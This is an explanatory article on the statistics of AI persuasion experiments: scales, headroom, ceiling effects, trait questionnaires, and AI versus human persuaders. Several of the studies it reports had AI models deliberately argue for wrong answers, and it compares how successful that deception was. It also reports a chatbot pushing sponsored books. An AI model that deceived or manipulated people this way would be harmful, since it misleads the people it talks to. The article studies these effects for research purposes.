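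The log-odds of success fell by 0.12 for every extra 10 points of initial confidence within the first experiment, and by 0.24 to 0.28 within the others. At the first experiment's rate, an increase in confidence from 22% to 95% would lower a success rate of 84% to about 69%. At the steepest rate, the same increase would lower it to about 40%, close to the 42% in the third experiment. This rough agreement supports the idea that confidence explains much of the drop, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to be confident, so something correlated with confidence might be responsible.

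One possible explanation for the drop in the AI's success rate is that picking questions by confidence changed which ones people discussed. In the first two experiments, about one in five final questions was whether a passenger in a plane at 30,000 feet can see both coasts of Ireland. In the third, only one person out of 420 had this as their final question. The sourdough question and one about the number of possible chess positions together made up 2% of final questions in the first two experiments and 25% in the third, so the AI had to defend day 5 as the sourdough answer much more often. That can't explain most of the drop, because sourdough was only 11% of final questions. Even if the AI had lost every one of those conversations, its success rate on the rest would have been only about 47%.

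Everyone in the third experiment was also right about the final question, whereas only about half were in the first two. Whether people are right matters more when they are confident. In the pooled data from all four experiments, the AI's predicted success rate against people who were right fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90%. Against people who were wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%. People who are confident and right may know something that helps them see through a bad argument. The 42% therefore applies to people who are confidently right, and the AI would probably do better against people who are confidently wrong.

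The fourth experiment shows how much the other conditions matter. People were almost as confident as in the third, but the AI succeeded about 71% of the time. It argued for the truth in about half of these conversations, and no group had an advisor that was always wrong. The researchers also switched to a newer model, recruited older participants online instead of students, and dropped six questions on which the AI had conceded most. Any of these changes could have raised the success rate, and we can't tell from the experiments how much each contributed.

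### Headroom

Although the success rate halved, the average change in confidence was about 39 points both across the first two experiments and in the third experiment's conversations. The often-quoted high of 48 points comes from a single group in the first experiment, and that group's advisor had always been right.

These two results are consistent because of *headroom*, which is how far a persuadee can move towards the persuader's position before reaching the end of the scale. Jones and colleagues measured confidence from −100, for someone certain of their own answer, to +100, for someone certain of the persuader's. They halved the changes, so that moving from one end to the other counts as 100 points. Someone who is 22% sure of their own answer starts at −22 and can move by at most 61 points, while someone who is 95% sure can move by up to 97.5.

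People who switch sides therefore count for more if they started out confident. In the first experiment, participants were on average 21% confident in their answer before the final conversation and 76% confident afterwards. A participant with these averages who switched sides moved from −21 to +76, which counts as 48.5 points. One who held out moved from −21 to −76, which counts as 27.5 points in the wrong direction. With 79% switching, the average is about 33 points, which matches the published figure. In the third experiment, a typical switcher went from 95% sure of one answer to about 81% sure of the other, a change of 88 points, so the AI could get a similar average with about half as many people switching.

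Headroom also depends on which side the AI takes. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the AI disagreed with the participant twice and agreed twice. Confidence moved 53 points towards the AI's answer when it disagreed and 8 points away when it agreed. Participants started out 87% confident on average, so when the AI agreed, they could move at most 6.5 points towards its answer but much further away from it. The AI may not have caused the 8-point fall, because second answers tend to be less extreme anyway.

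An experiment in which the AI always argues against the participant will produce a larger average effect than one in which it takes a random side, even if the AI and the participants are the same. Jones and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why their effects were much larger than the 5 to 15 points typical of other studies. In conversations where people didn't learn the right answers, the AI's effect was 23 points when they averaged over cases where it agreed and disagreed with the participant.

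They also point to the type of question. Physics questions, such as where a helium balloon goes when a car accelerates, don't bear on anyone's identity, and people may be readier to defer to an AI about physics than about politics or ethics. Their participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers. The experiments didn't vary any of these things, so we don't know how much of the gap each one explains.

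### Interactions that come from the scale

Researchers often want to know whether one persuader's advantage over another varies across items. Statisticians call such variation an *interaction*. Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure persuasion.

Suppose one persuader is better than another by one unit of log-odds on every item. On an item of medium resistance, their log-odds might be 0.5 and −0.5, which means success rates of 62% and 38%. On a much harder item, log-odds of −2 and −3 mean success rates of 12% and 5%. A researcher who compared percentages would find an advantage of 24 points on the medium item and 7 points on the hard one, and might conclude that the better persuader loses much of its advantage on harder items, even though the difference in log-odds is the same on both.

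In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether a good track record helps an AI more in conversation than it helps a one-line hint. Among people who learned the right answers, an AI that had always been right succeeded in 67% of final conversations and one that had always been wrong in 21%, a difference of 46 percentage points. For hints, the rates were 25% and 6%, a difference of 19 points. The difference in percentage points is more than twice as large for conversations, but in log-odds the differences are about 2.0 and 1.7. The planned test used log-odds and found no significant interaction (p = 0.57). With the change in confidence as the outcome, the interaction was just significant (p = 0.049).

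Jones and colleagues treated the first result as the main one because they had chosen that measure in advance. They concluded that the data fit a simple explanation, in which people learn an advisor's reliability the same way whether it chats or just gives an answer. That's reasonable, but the test had only 209 participants, and failing to find an interaction in log-odds doesn't rule out a real difference in percentages. The difference between 46 and 19 points still matters if we want to know how many more people a trusted chatbot would mislead.

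Some interactions don't depend on the scale in this way. The advantage of arguing for the truth grew with the participant's confidence on all three measures. Between 50% and 90% confidence, it rose from about 1 to 17 percentage points in success rate and from 5 to 14 points in confidence change, and the interaction in log-odds was also significant. If one persuader is better on some items and the other is better on the rest, the interaction holds on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order.

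### Does difficulty change the AI's lead over humans?

Liu and colleagues tested directly whether the AI's advantage over human persuaders depends on how hard the question is. Their first study used 54 questions of three kinds, 18 of each:

- Trivia questions were true-or-false statements, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia.
- "Illusion" questions paired the right answer with an invented one. One asked whether the longest river in South America is the Amazon or the "Oiticica".
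- Forecasting questions were about events two weeks away, such as whether Tesla's share price would rise.

Of the people who took the ten-question quiz, 180 worked alone, 354 had Claude as their persuader and 354 had a human. For each question, software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. For forecasting questions, the recent trend counted as the right answer. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive human persuaders won a £10 bonus.

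In 67.5% of cases, people gave the answer Claude argued for, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. The rates were 88.6% for Claude and 85.1% for humans when the persuader argued for the right answer, and 45.7% and 35.4% when the persuader argued for the wrong one.

These figures depended heavily on the mix of questions. Without the forecasting questions, Claude's success rate fell to 40.0% when it argued for wrong answers and rose to 94.0% when it argued for right ones. This makes sense because people often know whether Canberra is the capital of Australia but can't know where Tesla's share price will be in two weeks.

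In a follow-up study, Liu and colleagues tested another AI, DeepSeek v3, and replaced the forecasting questions with ones about finance and conspiracy theories. They had no new human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first study, using only the trivia and illusion questions. When arguing for wrong answers, DeepSeek succeeded 34.7% of the time and humans 28.2%. Using the humans' average over all the questions in the first study, 35.4%, would have erased DeepSeek's lead. Even with matched questions, this comparison is weaker than the one for Claude because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or the other.

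To test whether Claude's advantage varied with a question's difficulty, measured by the share of people who got it right alone, the researchers left out 12 questions that more than 90% of people got right alone. They fitted a logistic model to the remaining 42, with random effects for people and questions. Claude's advantage was 0.42 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of success by 1.53. Its interaction with unaided accuracy was −0.10 and far from significant (p = 0.81). Even if this estimate were exact, the advantage would shrink only from 0.42 on a question that half of people get right alone to 0.38 on one that 90% get right.

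But the test can't rule out a substantial interaction. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.4, so the data are compatible with Claude's advantage nearly vanishing between those two questions or growing by about two thirds. The measure of difficulty was also noisy, which tends to pull an estimated interaction towards zero. On average, only about 33 people answered each question alone, so a question's accuracy has a standard error of around 8 percentage points. The test also covers only the first of the three meanings of difficulty, so it doesn't show whether Claude's lead depends on how confident someone is or on how hard the answer is to defend.

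Whether Claude seems to have a special talent for deception also depends on the scale and the statistical model. On the same 42 questions, Claude's lead over humans was 2.7 percentage points when arguing for right answers and 9.7 points when arguing for wrong ones. But in separate logistic models for the two cases, Claude's odds of success were a similar multiple of humans' odds, at 1.54 and 1.64. Some of this similarity comes from the models' terms for people and questions, because the ratios calculated directly from the overall percentages are about 1.2 and 1.5.

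### Ceilings and adjusted scores

When most people already give the answer that the persuader wants, the score can't rise much further, which is called a *ceiling effect*. In the quiz, people who worked alone got 70.2% right, so an AI arguing for right answers could raise accuracy by at most 29.8 points, while one arguing for wrong answers could lower it by up to 70.2. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain why deception looked more powerful than honest persuasion.

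One remedy is to divide the change by the headroom. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers, which is 41% of the 29.8 points available. Here are its results on three scales, all calculated from the average accuracies:

| Measure | Claude argues for the right answer | Claude argues for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | +12.2 | −15.1 |
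| Change in log-odds of a correct answer | +0.69 | −0.65 |
| Share of headroom used | 41% | 22% |

Claude was more effective at deception than at honest persuasion in the first row, about equally effective at both in the second, and almost twice as effective at honest persuasion in the third. Choosing different questions can reverse the order even on a single scale. When Liu and colleagues left out the 12 easiest questions, the gain from honest persuasion grew to 15.3 points and the loss from deception shrank to 10.9.

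Dividing by headroom can make comparisons between items fairer. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, it would also have revealed a difference between the first two and the third that the average change in confidence hid. The AI shifted confidence by about 64% of the headroom when people were unsure and 40% when they were confidently right.

But the adjusted score counts a move from 0 to 50 the same as a move from 90 to 95, because each covers half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The second move may be harder, if the last few doubters are the hardest to convince, or easier, if people who nearly agree are easily persuaded to agree a little more.

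The adjusted score is also very sensitive to noise when there is little headroom. Someone whose real opinion is 70 might carelessly answer 95 the first time and 70 the second. They would appear to have lost 25 points out of a headroom of 5, a score of −500%. A few such scores can dominate an average. Someone who starts at 100 has no score, because we can't divide by zero, and leaving these people out changes the group that the study describes.

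The order of averaging also changes the result. If one person moves from 20 to 40 and another from 95 to 100, they use 25% and 100% of their headroom, for an average of 62.5%. Dividing their combined movement of 25 points by their combined headroom of 85 points gives only 29%. This second method is more stable because it gives less weight to people with very little headroom, but it no longer describes the average person.

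Leaving out very easy questions, as Liu and colleagues did, avoids dividing by tiny numbers, but the result then applies only to the remaining questions. Claude's lead over humans in honest persuasion shrank from 3.5 points to 2.7 and was no longer statistically significant. If a ceiling effect were the only factor, we would expect the lead to grow, since the remaining questions left more room for a difference to appear. The change is small enough to be due to chance, and using fewer questions also makes the estimate less precise.

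Liu and colleagues suggest choosing questions that about 50% of people get right on their own, which leaves equal room for persuasion in both directions. That would fix the imbalance in the quiz, but it wouldn't make scores comparable between studies. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants got 49% of the 30 questions right on their own. All four experiments used questions from the same pool, but the AI's success rate in the final conversation ranged from 42% to 89%.

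## Measuring susceptibility as a personal trait

Two people can be equally sure of their answers to the same question, yet one gives in to an AI and the other doesn't. If the same person tends to give in across many conversations, we can call this a trait, like extraversion. Psychologists usually measure traits by asking people about themselves, which takes a few minutes and doesn't require a persuader. But people's descriptions of themselves may have little to do with how they behave.

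### How to judge a trait scale

A trait scale is a list of statements that people rate, for example from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). A person's score is usually their average rating.

Researchers want a scale to be *reliable*, meaning that differences in scores mostly reflect real differences between people and not random error. They usually estimate reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which in its standardised form is

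alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between them. Six statements with an average correlation of 0.4 give an alpha of 0.8, which most psychologists consider good. But 54 statements with an average correlation of only 0.07 also give 0.8. A high alpha on a long scale therefore doesn't show that the statements all measure the same thing.

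Researchers use *factor analysis* to find out how many things a scale measures. It identifies groups of statements that a person tends to answer similarly. Researchers should then check that the same groups appear in a new sample, because some groupings arise by chance.

A scale can pass both tests and still fail to predict behaviour, because people might answer ten questions about their own gullibility very consistently and be wrong about themselves. So researchers also need to compare scores with what people do.

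Finally, the scale should work the same way in different groups, which psychologists call *measurement invariance*. Suppose a scale includes the statement "I often click on online offers." Older people might disagree more because they spend less time online, and would then look less susceptible than equally susceptible younger people. Comparing the average scores of two groups is only fair if people with the same level of the trait give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to.

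### The Susceptibility to Persuasion scale

Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018), in *We will make you like our research*, developed the Susceptibility to Persuasion-II scale (StP-II) mainly to study why people fall for scams. They started with 138 statements from existing questionnaires and cut them down to 54, in ten subscales:

- premeditation, self-control and need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys thinking hard
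- sensation seeking and willingness to take risks
- the desire to be consistent, to be unique and to avoid being similar to others
- sensitivity to social influence and attitude towards advertising

The first sample was 779 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Almost half were born in India and almost half in the United States. The second was 6,609 readers of the BBC Future website who chose to take part. Of these, 71% were men and 76% had a degree.

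Alpha for the whole scale was high, at about 0.95 among the paid workers and 0.82 among the BBC readers, but these values imply an average correlation between statements of about 0.25 in the first sample and only 0.08 in the second. One possible reason for the difference is that some paid workers tended to agree with whatever they read, which makes all the statements correlate. The same ten groups of statements appeared in both samples, so the scale looks more like ten short questionnaires than a measure of one trait.

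To see whether the scale predicted behaviour, Modic and colleagues asked the BBC readers about ten common scams, such as emails announcing a lottery win. Readers with higher scores had found the scams more believable, but the correlation was only 0.25. A model with all ten subscales explained about 10% of the variation in whether people found any of the scams plausible (Nagelkerke's R²). The model for losing money or something else of value explained 31%, but most of that came from whether the person had responded to a scammer, which wasn't part of the scale. Premeditation explained the most variation in people's answers to the questionnaire, but it didn't significantly predict any of the three overall outcomes.

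The scam outcomes were also self-reported in the same questionnaire. Someone embarrassed about losing money might hide both the loss and their lack of self-control. Modic and colleagues acknowledged that their data could not show that the scale works outside scams.

They also made a 30-item version with three statements per subscale, which had an alpha of about 0.91. *Validation of the brief version of the Susceptibility to Persuasion-II scale* (Tang, Lam and Garrett, 2024) tested this version in the Canadian general population, including whether it worked the same way across age and gender. Tang and colleagues concluded that it was a valid and reliable measure of personality traits associated with falling for scams. They also found that younger people and men scored higher on most subscales than older people and women. That doesn't tell us whether an AI would persuade young men more easily,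 because the study was about scams and the scale has no questions about AI.

### What the scale predicts about AI persuasion

Jones and colleagues gave the StP-II to participants in their first three experiments, in which an advisor argued for right or wrong answers to reasoning questions. Across the pooled experiments, each additional standard deviation on the scale was associated with a success rate 3.9 percentage points higher and a confidence change 3.0 points larger. The advisor would succeed about 8 points more often with someone one standard deviation above average than with someone one standard deviation below. By comparison, the advisor's track record made a 46-point difference in the third experiment's conversations when people learned the right answers.

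The estimates were positive and of similar size in all three experiments, but for the success rate, only the third experiment's estimate was clearly different from zero. We would expect this pattern from a small effect and small samples. An effect of 3.9 points per standard deviation corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.08 with the outcome of a single attempt, and reliably detecting a correlation that small takes about 1,200 independent attempts. Each participant disagreed with the advisor three times, so the first two experiments had fewer than 400 attempts each and the third had 1,260.

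Most of the association came from need for cognition. People who reported less enjoyment of thinking were easier to persuade, by 3.9 points per standard deviation, so the six statements measuring this trait predicted success as well as all 54 did. After correction for testing ten subscales, this result was significant for confidence change (p = 0.009) but not quite significant for success (p = 0.054). A positive attitude towards advertising and a lack of premeditation had weaker associations, which were not significant after the correction.

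Jones and colleagues suggest that people low in need for cognition, who dislike effortful thinking, may not bother to pick apart a fluent, information-dense argument. That's plausible, but there are at least two other explanations. Participants filled in the need-for-cognition scale after the conversations, and losing several arguments about physics might have made some of them less fond of hard thinking. The experiments also had no control group, so people low in need for cognition may just be more likely to change their answers for any reason.

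Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly in those fields and were more confident. But they weren't significantly harder to persuade in any field, and in probability they were slightly easier to persuade (p = 0.036). Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", and most participants were undergraduates, so these results are weak evidence about whether real expertise, such as a physicist's, makes people harder to persuade.

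### How noise hides a connection

A correlation of 0.08 between a questionnaire and a conversation understates the connection between the underlying traits, because random error in either measure weakens it:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the outcome)

A single conversation is a very noisy measure of susceptibility. In the earlier imaginary population, where an AI persuaded 75% of people once and 61% twice in a row, the correlation between the two conversations is about 0.25, which is the reliability of one conversation. If the questionnaire's reliability is 0.8, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities is about 0.45. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.08 by this figure would give a true correlation of about 0.18.

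Real conversations may be noisier than that. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, the total standard deviation was 20 points, and the standard deviation from chance was about 15. These figures imply a reliability of about 0.44 for all ten questions together and only about 0.07 for a single question. With such noisy outcomes, the true correlation would be about 0.34.

Even if the true correlation were 0.34, the questionnaire would explain only about 12% of the variation in susceptibility. The correction also doesn't improve predictions, so someone who has only the questionnaire scores still can't predict well who will give in during the next conversation.

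Error can also make a correlation too strong when the same error affects both measures. People who tend to choose high numbers on any scale will score high on both a trait questionnaire and a question about how much an AI influenced them. This matters for studies in which people rate how much they were persuaded.

### Talk2AI

The largest recent study of personality and AI conversations is *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026). It analysed 3,080 conversations with 770 Italian adults in a project called Talk2AI. Each participant discussed one topic (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation) with one AI in four conversations, one week apart. Before each conversation, participants answered questions about their trust in AI, need for cognition and personality.

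*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact instructions, which differ a lot from those in a normal persuasion experiment. Participants first wrote at least 50 words about their views. The software then told the AI to point out any fallacies in their arguments, but did not give it a position to defend. It also offered participants ready-made ways to challenge the AI, such as asking whether it was sure.

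Afterwards, participants rated how convinced they were of their initial arguments, how much the conversation had changed their opinion, and how human the AI had seemed. They also imagined dividing €100 between themselves and a relevant charity.

The researchers used two methods to see how well they could explain these answers. A random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, predicted them from features of the person and the conversation. Mixed models used similar features, first alone and then with a random effect for each person. These are the shares of variance explained:

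| Outcome | Random forest | Mixed model, measured features only | Mixed model, with person effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seemed human | 44% | 21% | 64% |
| Opinion change | 34% | 17% | 55% |
| Conviction | 26% | 11% | 44% |
| Money kept | 24% | 6% | 43% |

For opinion change, the person effects add 38 percentage points. So participants differed consistently in how much change they reported, and the questionnaires and other features did not account for most of this difference. The random forest's figures may be too high if conversations from the same person were in both the training and test data, because a combination of details such as age and household size can identify someone.

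People reported more opinion change if they trusted AI more, were more agreeable and extraverted, or had a higher need for cognition. Trust in AI was the strongest predictor.

The person effects include differences in how people use rating scales as well as differences in susceptibility. Because each person kept the same topic and AI throughout, it is also impossible to tell whether someone is easily influenced in general or only by Claude about climate change.

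The title's claim that AI can persuade "only" susceptible people goes further than the evidence. The study had no control group, and participants did not rate their agreement with a specific claim before and after each conversation. The opinion-change question also didn't measure direction, so someone could report a large change because the AI had strengthened their view. In one example record that Carrillo and colleagues print, a participant rated their conviction in their initial arguments at 100 and their opinion change at 50. Carrillo and colleagues recommend reading the opinion-change answers as people's sense of having been influenced.

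### Does enjoying thought protect people?

Jones and colleagues found that people with a higher need for cognition were harder to persuade, but in Talk2AI such people reported more opinion change. Jones and colleagues accounted for the StP-II's reverse scoring of this trait, in which a high number means a low need for cognition, and Talk2AI's scores run in the normal direction, so a sign error doesn't explain the disagreement.

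The studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

| | Jones and colleagues | Talk2AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Answers and confidence before and after | Self-rated opinion change |
| The AI's task | Argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong | Point out fallacies in the person's arguments |
| Topics | Reasoning questions with a right answer | Climate change, maths anxiety, health misinformation |
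| Trait questionnaire | After all the conversations | Before each conversation |
| Participants | US undergraduates | Italian adults aged 18 to 69 |

The most important difference is probably the outcome each study measured. People who enjoy thinking may notice and report small changes in their views, such as learning about a new consideration, without giving up their original position. Those changes would count as opinion change in Talk2AI but not as success for the advisor in the other study.

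What the AI argued may matter too, since careful thought should help people reject bad arguments and accept good ones. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI often had to defend a false answer, whereas in Talk2AI it could make reasonable points. If this is the explanation, need for cognition should protect people more against false claims than against true ones. The pooled analysis controlled for whether the claim was true, but that doesn't test whether the trait's effect differs between true and false claims.

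Another possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire. The need-for-cognition statements in the StP-II describe people who *dislike* thinking, so someone who agrees with all of them gets a low need-for-cognition score. Four of the six statements in Talk2AI describe people who like thinking, so the same person gets a high score on those. If such people also readily agree with an AI, or report that it influenced them, this tendency could produce both findings. Carrillo and colleagues scored the four positive statements separately from the two negative ones, and their data are public, so researchers could check this. The tendency would make opinion change rise with scores on the positive statements and fall with scores on the negative ones, when the negative ones are reversed so that a higher score means liking thinking more.

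Talk2AI also lost most of its participants. Of 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished all four conversations and 770 remained after quality checks. People who dislike thinking would be especially likely to quit a study that requires so much writing, and those who stayed may be unusual in other ways. Excluding people who gave the same answer to every questionnaire item removed only the most obvious careless responders.

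More than one of these explanations could be true, and we can't tell how much each contributes. The study by Jones and colleagues is better evidence for predicting whether an AI can talk someone out of an answer, because it recorded answers before and after. Talk2AI is better evidence of who feels influenced.

### Susceptibility to AI and to people

The StP-II assumes that someone who is easy to persuade is easy for anyone to persuade. But people may behave differently when they think they are talking to a machine.

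*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which a language model argued against each participant's initial view on a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were persuaded more.

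The researchers suggest that people see little point in trying to change an AI's mind. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many described its opinions as fixed in advance or not real opinions at all. Only the label differed, so the experiments isolate its effect much better than comparing a real human with a real AI would.

Jones and colleagues looked at people's beliefs about their partner in a less controlled way. In their fourth experiment, they didn't tell participants whether the advisor was human. Of those who talked to a human, 53% thought their advisor was an AI, and persuasion in this group differed by only 4 percentage points from persuasion among the rest. That doesn't contradict Tomaino, because about 120 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and they guessed after the conversation, when being persuaded might have influenced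 their guesses.

The same experiment suggests that past accuracy affects an AI's persuasiveness more than a human's. An AI that had always been right succeeded in 90% of final conversations, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%. However, the human advisors wrote shorter messages and sometimes gave bad explanations for correct answers, so the difference may not come from how people think about AI.

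We would need to treat susceptibility to AI as a separate trait only if the label affected some people much more than others. An average effect of the label doesn't show this. If the label made everyone easier to persuade by the same amount, the people who are easiest for an AI to persuade would also be the easiest for a human, and the earlier model would represent the effect as a higher persuader strength. Trust in AI is an obvious candidate to explain why the label might affect people differently, but we can't test this with Talk2AI because none of its participants talked to a human.

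To find out, researchers would have to have the same people talk to both kinds of partner several times and check whether their two susceptibilities correlate. They would also have to correct for noise, because if each set of conversations had a reliability of 0.44, like the ten-question quiz, even two identical traits would correlate at only 0.44 and could be mistaken for different ones.

### Inferring susceptibility from behaviour

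Researchers can avoid self-descriptions by measuring what people do under pressure. In the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, an established test of this kind, people answer misleading questions, are told they have made mistakes, and must answer again. The Yield score measures how readily they accept the misleading suggestions, and the Shift score measures how often they change their answers under pressure. Hein, Scheuble and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale*, tested an online version on 560 students and found that Yield and Shift were separate factors, so a single score per person isn't enough even within this one short test.

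For AI persuasion, the behavioural equivalent is a series of conversations on different items. We can use the formula for alpha to work out how many are needed, with conversations in place of statements. If two conversations with the same person correlate at 0.25, twelve conversations give a reliability of 0.8. If they correlate at only 0.07, the same reliability takes more than 50 conversations, which few people would sit through.

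A sensible compromise is to use the questionnaire within the statistical model:

susceptibility of person p = b × questionnaire score of person p + remainder for person p

The first term lets researchers learn something about people who had only one or two conversations, and the remainder is everything the questionnaire doesn't measure. If the remainder varies a lot between people, the questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing them. Jones and colleagues' pooled analysis is close to this model, since it includes the StP-II score and random effects for participants and questions. It has no control condition, however, so b may partly reflect changeability.

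## How much the effect varies from person to person

Questionnaires only weakly predict who will be persuaded by an AI. Either they miss what makes people susceptible, or people differ less in susceptibility than we tend to assume. To tell which, we need to know how much the AI's effect varies from person to person, and an experiment with one conversation per person can't measure that directly.

### What one conversation can reveal

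Suppose 50% of people switch to the AI's answer after talking to it, and 10% of the control group switch anyway. The average effect is 40 percentage points, which means the AI caused at least 40% of people to switch.

Some people would switch whether or not they talked to the AI, and some would switch only if they talked to it. Others might have come round on their own but dig in when a chatbot pushes them, so the AI puts them off. The rest would never switch. The experiment gives us two equations:

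moved by the AI + would switch either way = 50%

put off by the AI + would switch either way = 10%

The share who would switch either way could be anything from 0 to 10%. If it is 10%, the AI moved 40% of people and put nobody off. If it is zero, the AI moved 50% and put off 10%. With a larger sample, we could estimate the switching rates (50% with the AI and 10% without it) more precisely, but we still wouldn't know what share would switch either way.

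Researchers often assume that persuasion never stops someone from switching who would have switched on their own. Under that assumption, the AI persuaded exactly 40% of all participants, or 44% of the 90% who would not have switched on their own. Without the assumption, the share of that 90% could be as high as 56%.

The possible range for the share of people persuaded widens when more people in the control group do what the persuader wants. In the eBook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book with the persuasive chatbot and 26.8% with the neutral one, so the persuasive chatbot could have won over between 34% and 61% of people. If half of each group had chosen a sponsored book, the average effect would be zero, but the chatbot could still have persuaded half the people and put off the other half.

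Ratings have the same problem. Suppose the second ratings have a standard deviation of 27 points among people who talked to the AI and 24 in the control group. The standard deviation of the individual effects is then

√(27² + 24² − 2 × r × 27 × 24)

where r is the correlation between the rating a person would give after talking to the AI and the rating the same person would give otherwise. Nobody can measure r, because each person gives only one of the two ratings. If r is 1, the individual effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, so the AI moves almost everyone by a similar amount. If r is −1, the standard deviation is 51.

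A correlation near −1 is implausible because the AI would have to turn the proposal's strongest supporters into its strongest opponents. But even a correlation of 0.9 gives a standard deviation of about 12 points in individual effects. If those effects followed a bell curve with an average of 13 points, about one person in seven would move away from the AI's position.

We can't measure this from the change in each person's rating either, because part of that change would have happened without the AI. Suppose the changes have a standard deviation of 15 points with the AI and 12 without it. If the AI's effect on a person is unrelated to how much their rating would have changed without it, the effects have a standard deviation of √(15² − 12²), or 9 points. We can't check that assumption with only one conversation per person.

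These experiments can give good estimates of the average effect in a group, such as women or people who distrust AI. A *moderator* is a measured characteristic related to the size of the effect. Differences in the average effect between groups set a lower limit on how much the effect varies from person to person. If the average effect is 16 points in one half of the sample and 10 in the other, individual effects must have a standard deviation of at least 3 points. The standard deviation could be much larger, because effects may also vary within each half.

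### AI against five groups of humans

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. Three experiments measured attitudes to ten British policy proposals, and the fourth measured donations. The researchers recruited the persuadees from online survey participants and didn't tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. They used six AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI across the experiments.

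These are the attitude shifts compared with the control group:

| Persuader | Number of persuaders | Conversations | Preparation | Attitude shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 1,108 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 975 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 993 | Did well in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 1,030 | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 |
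| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the 56 | 1,081 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | | 1,396 | | About 10 |
| AI | | 6,489 in the first two experiments | | About 13 to 14 |

Several conditions favoured the humans. The debaters voted on which proposals to argue for, and all the other human persuaders used the same ones. The best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000. The selected laypeople came from a tournament in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations. The coaching tool showed debaters how much each earlier conversation had shifted the persuadee and what the AI would have said instead, but coaching did not significantly improve their results.

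The AI normally wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. So the AI's advantage probably comes mostly from how much information it provides in a conversation.

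The human persuaders varied little within each group, and even the best individual estimate fell short of the AI's average. The statistical model pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, which could hide an exceptionally persuasive person. But without that adjustment, only three of the 318 estimates, which include two for each coached debater, were significantly above the AI's average. If every human had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, about 16 would have been significantly above it by chance.

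The AI's advantage over humans ranged from 3.0 points on one policy proposal to 9.6 on another, a spread of 6.6 points. A rough calculation from the sample sizes and confidence intervals suggests that noise alone would produce a spread of 3 or 4 points if the true advantage were the same on all ten proposals. The advantage therefore probably depends on the issue.

In the donation experiment, the AI got people to give an average of 14.7 percentage points more of their £1 bonus than the canvassers did. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 points higher with the AI, and the average gift among those who gave was 12.9 points higher. The larger average gift suggests that the AI did more than turn a few refusals into gifts, but the two groups of donors aren't directly comparable, because the AI's donors include people who would have given nothing to a canvasser.

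The AI's average effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 in the follow-up survey, but these averages don't show how the effect varied from person to person. Everyone may have kept a small part of the change, or about one person in seven may have kept all of it while the rest returned to their old views.

### An advantage over humans is not an effect

Hackenburg and colleagues divided the people being persuaded into 49 overlapping groups based on 14 characteristics, including demographic, political and psychological traits. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of these groups, and ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points.

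Only initial attitude and knowledge of the issue made a significant difference to this advantage. The advantage was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement with the proposal and 3.7 points for people at the 75th. It was 7.0 points for people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points for people who knew more.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the result for initial agreement may partly reflect headroom, meaning how far a person can still move toward full agreement. Suppose an AI moves everyone 20% of the remaining distance to full agreement and a human moves everyone 12%. On a 100-point scale, someone who starts at 25 moves 15 points with the AI and 9 with the human, so the AI's advantage is 6 points. Someone who starts at 75 moves 5 points with the AI and 3 with the human, so the advantage is only 2. The advantage shrinks even though each persuader moves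 both people the same share of the remaining distance.

The result for knowledge fits the idea that the AI persuades people by supplying information, because someone who already knows the facts has less to learn from 37 claims. But knowledge wasn't randomly assigned, so something correlated with it could explain the result.

These tests concern the gap between AI and human persuaders, so they don't tell us whom the AI moves most. Here are two invented sets of effects that would both produce the published gaps of 7.0 and 5.4 points:

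| | Knows less: AI | Knows less: human | Knows more: AI | Knows more: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 13.0 | 7.6 |
| Scenario 2 | 16.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 4.6 |

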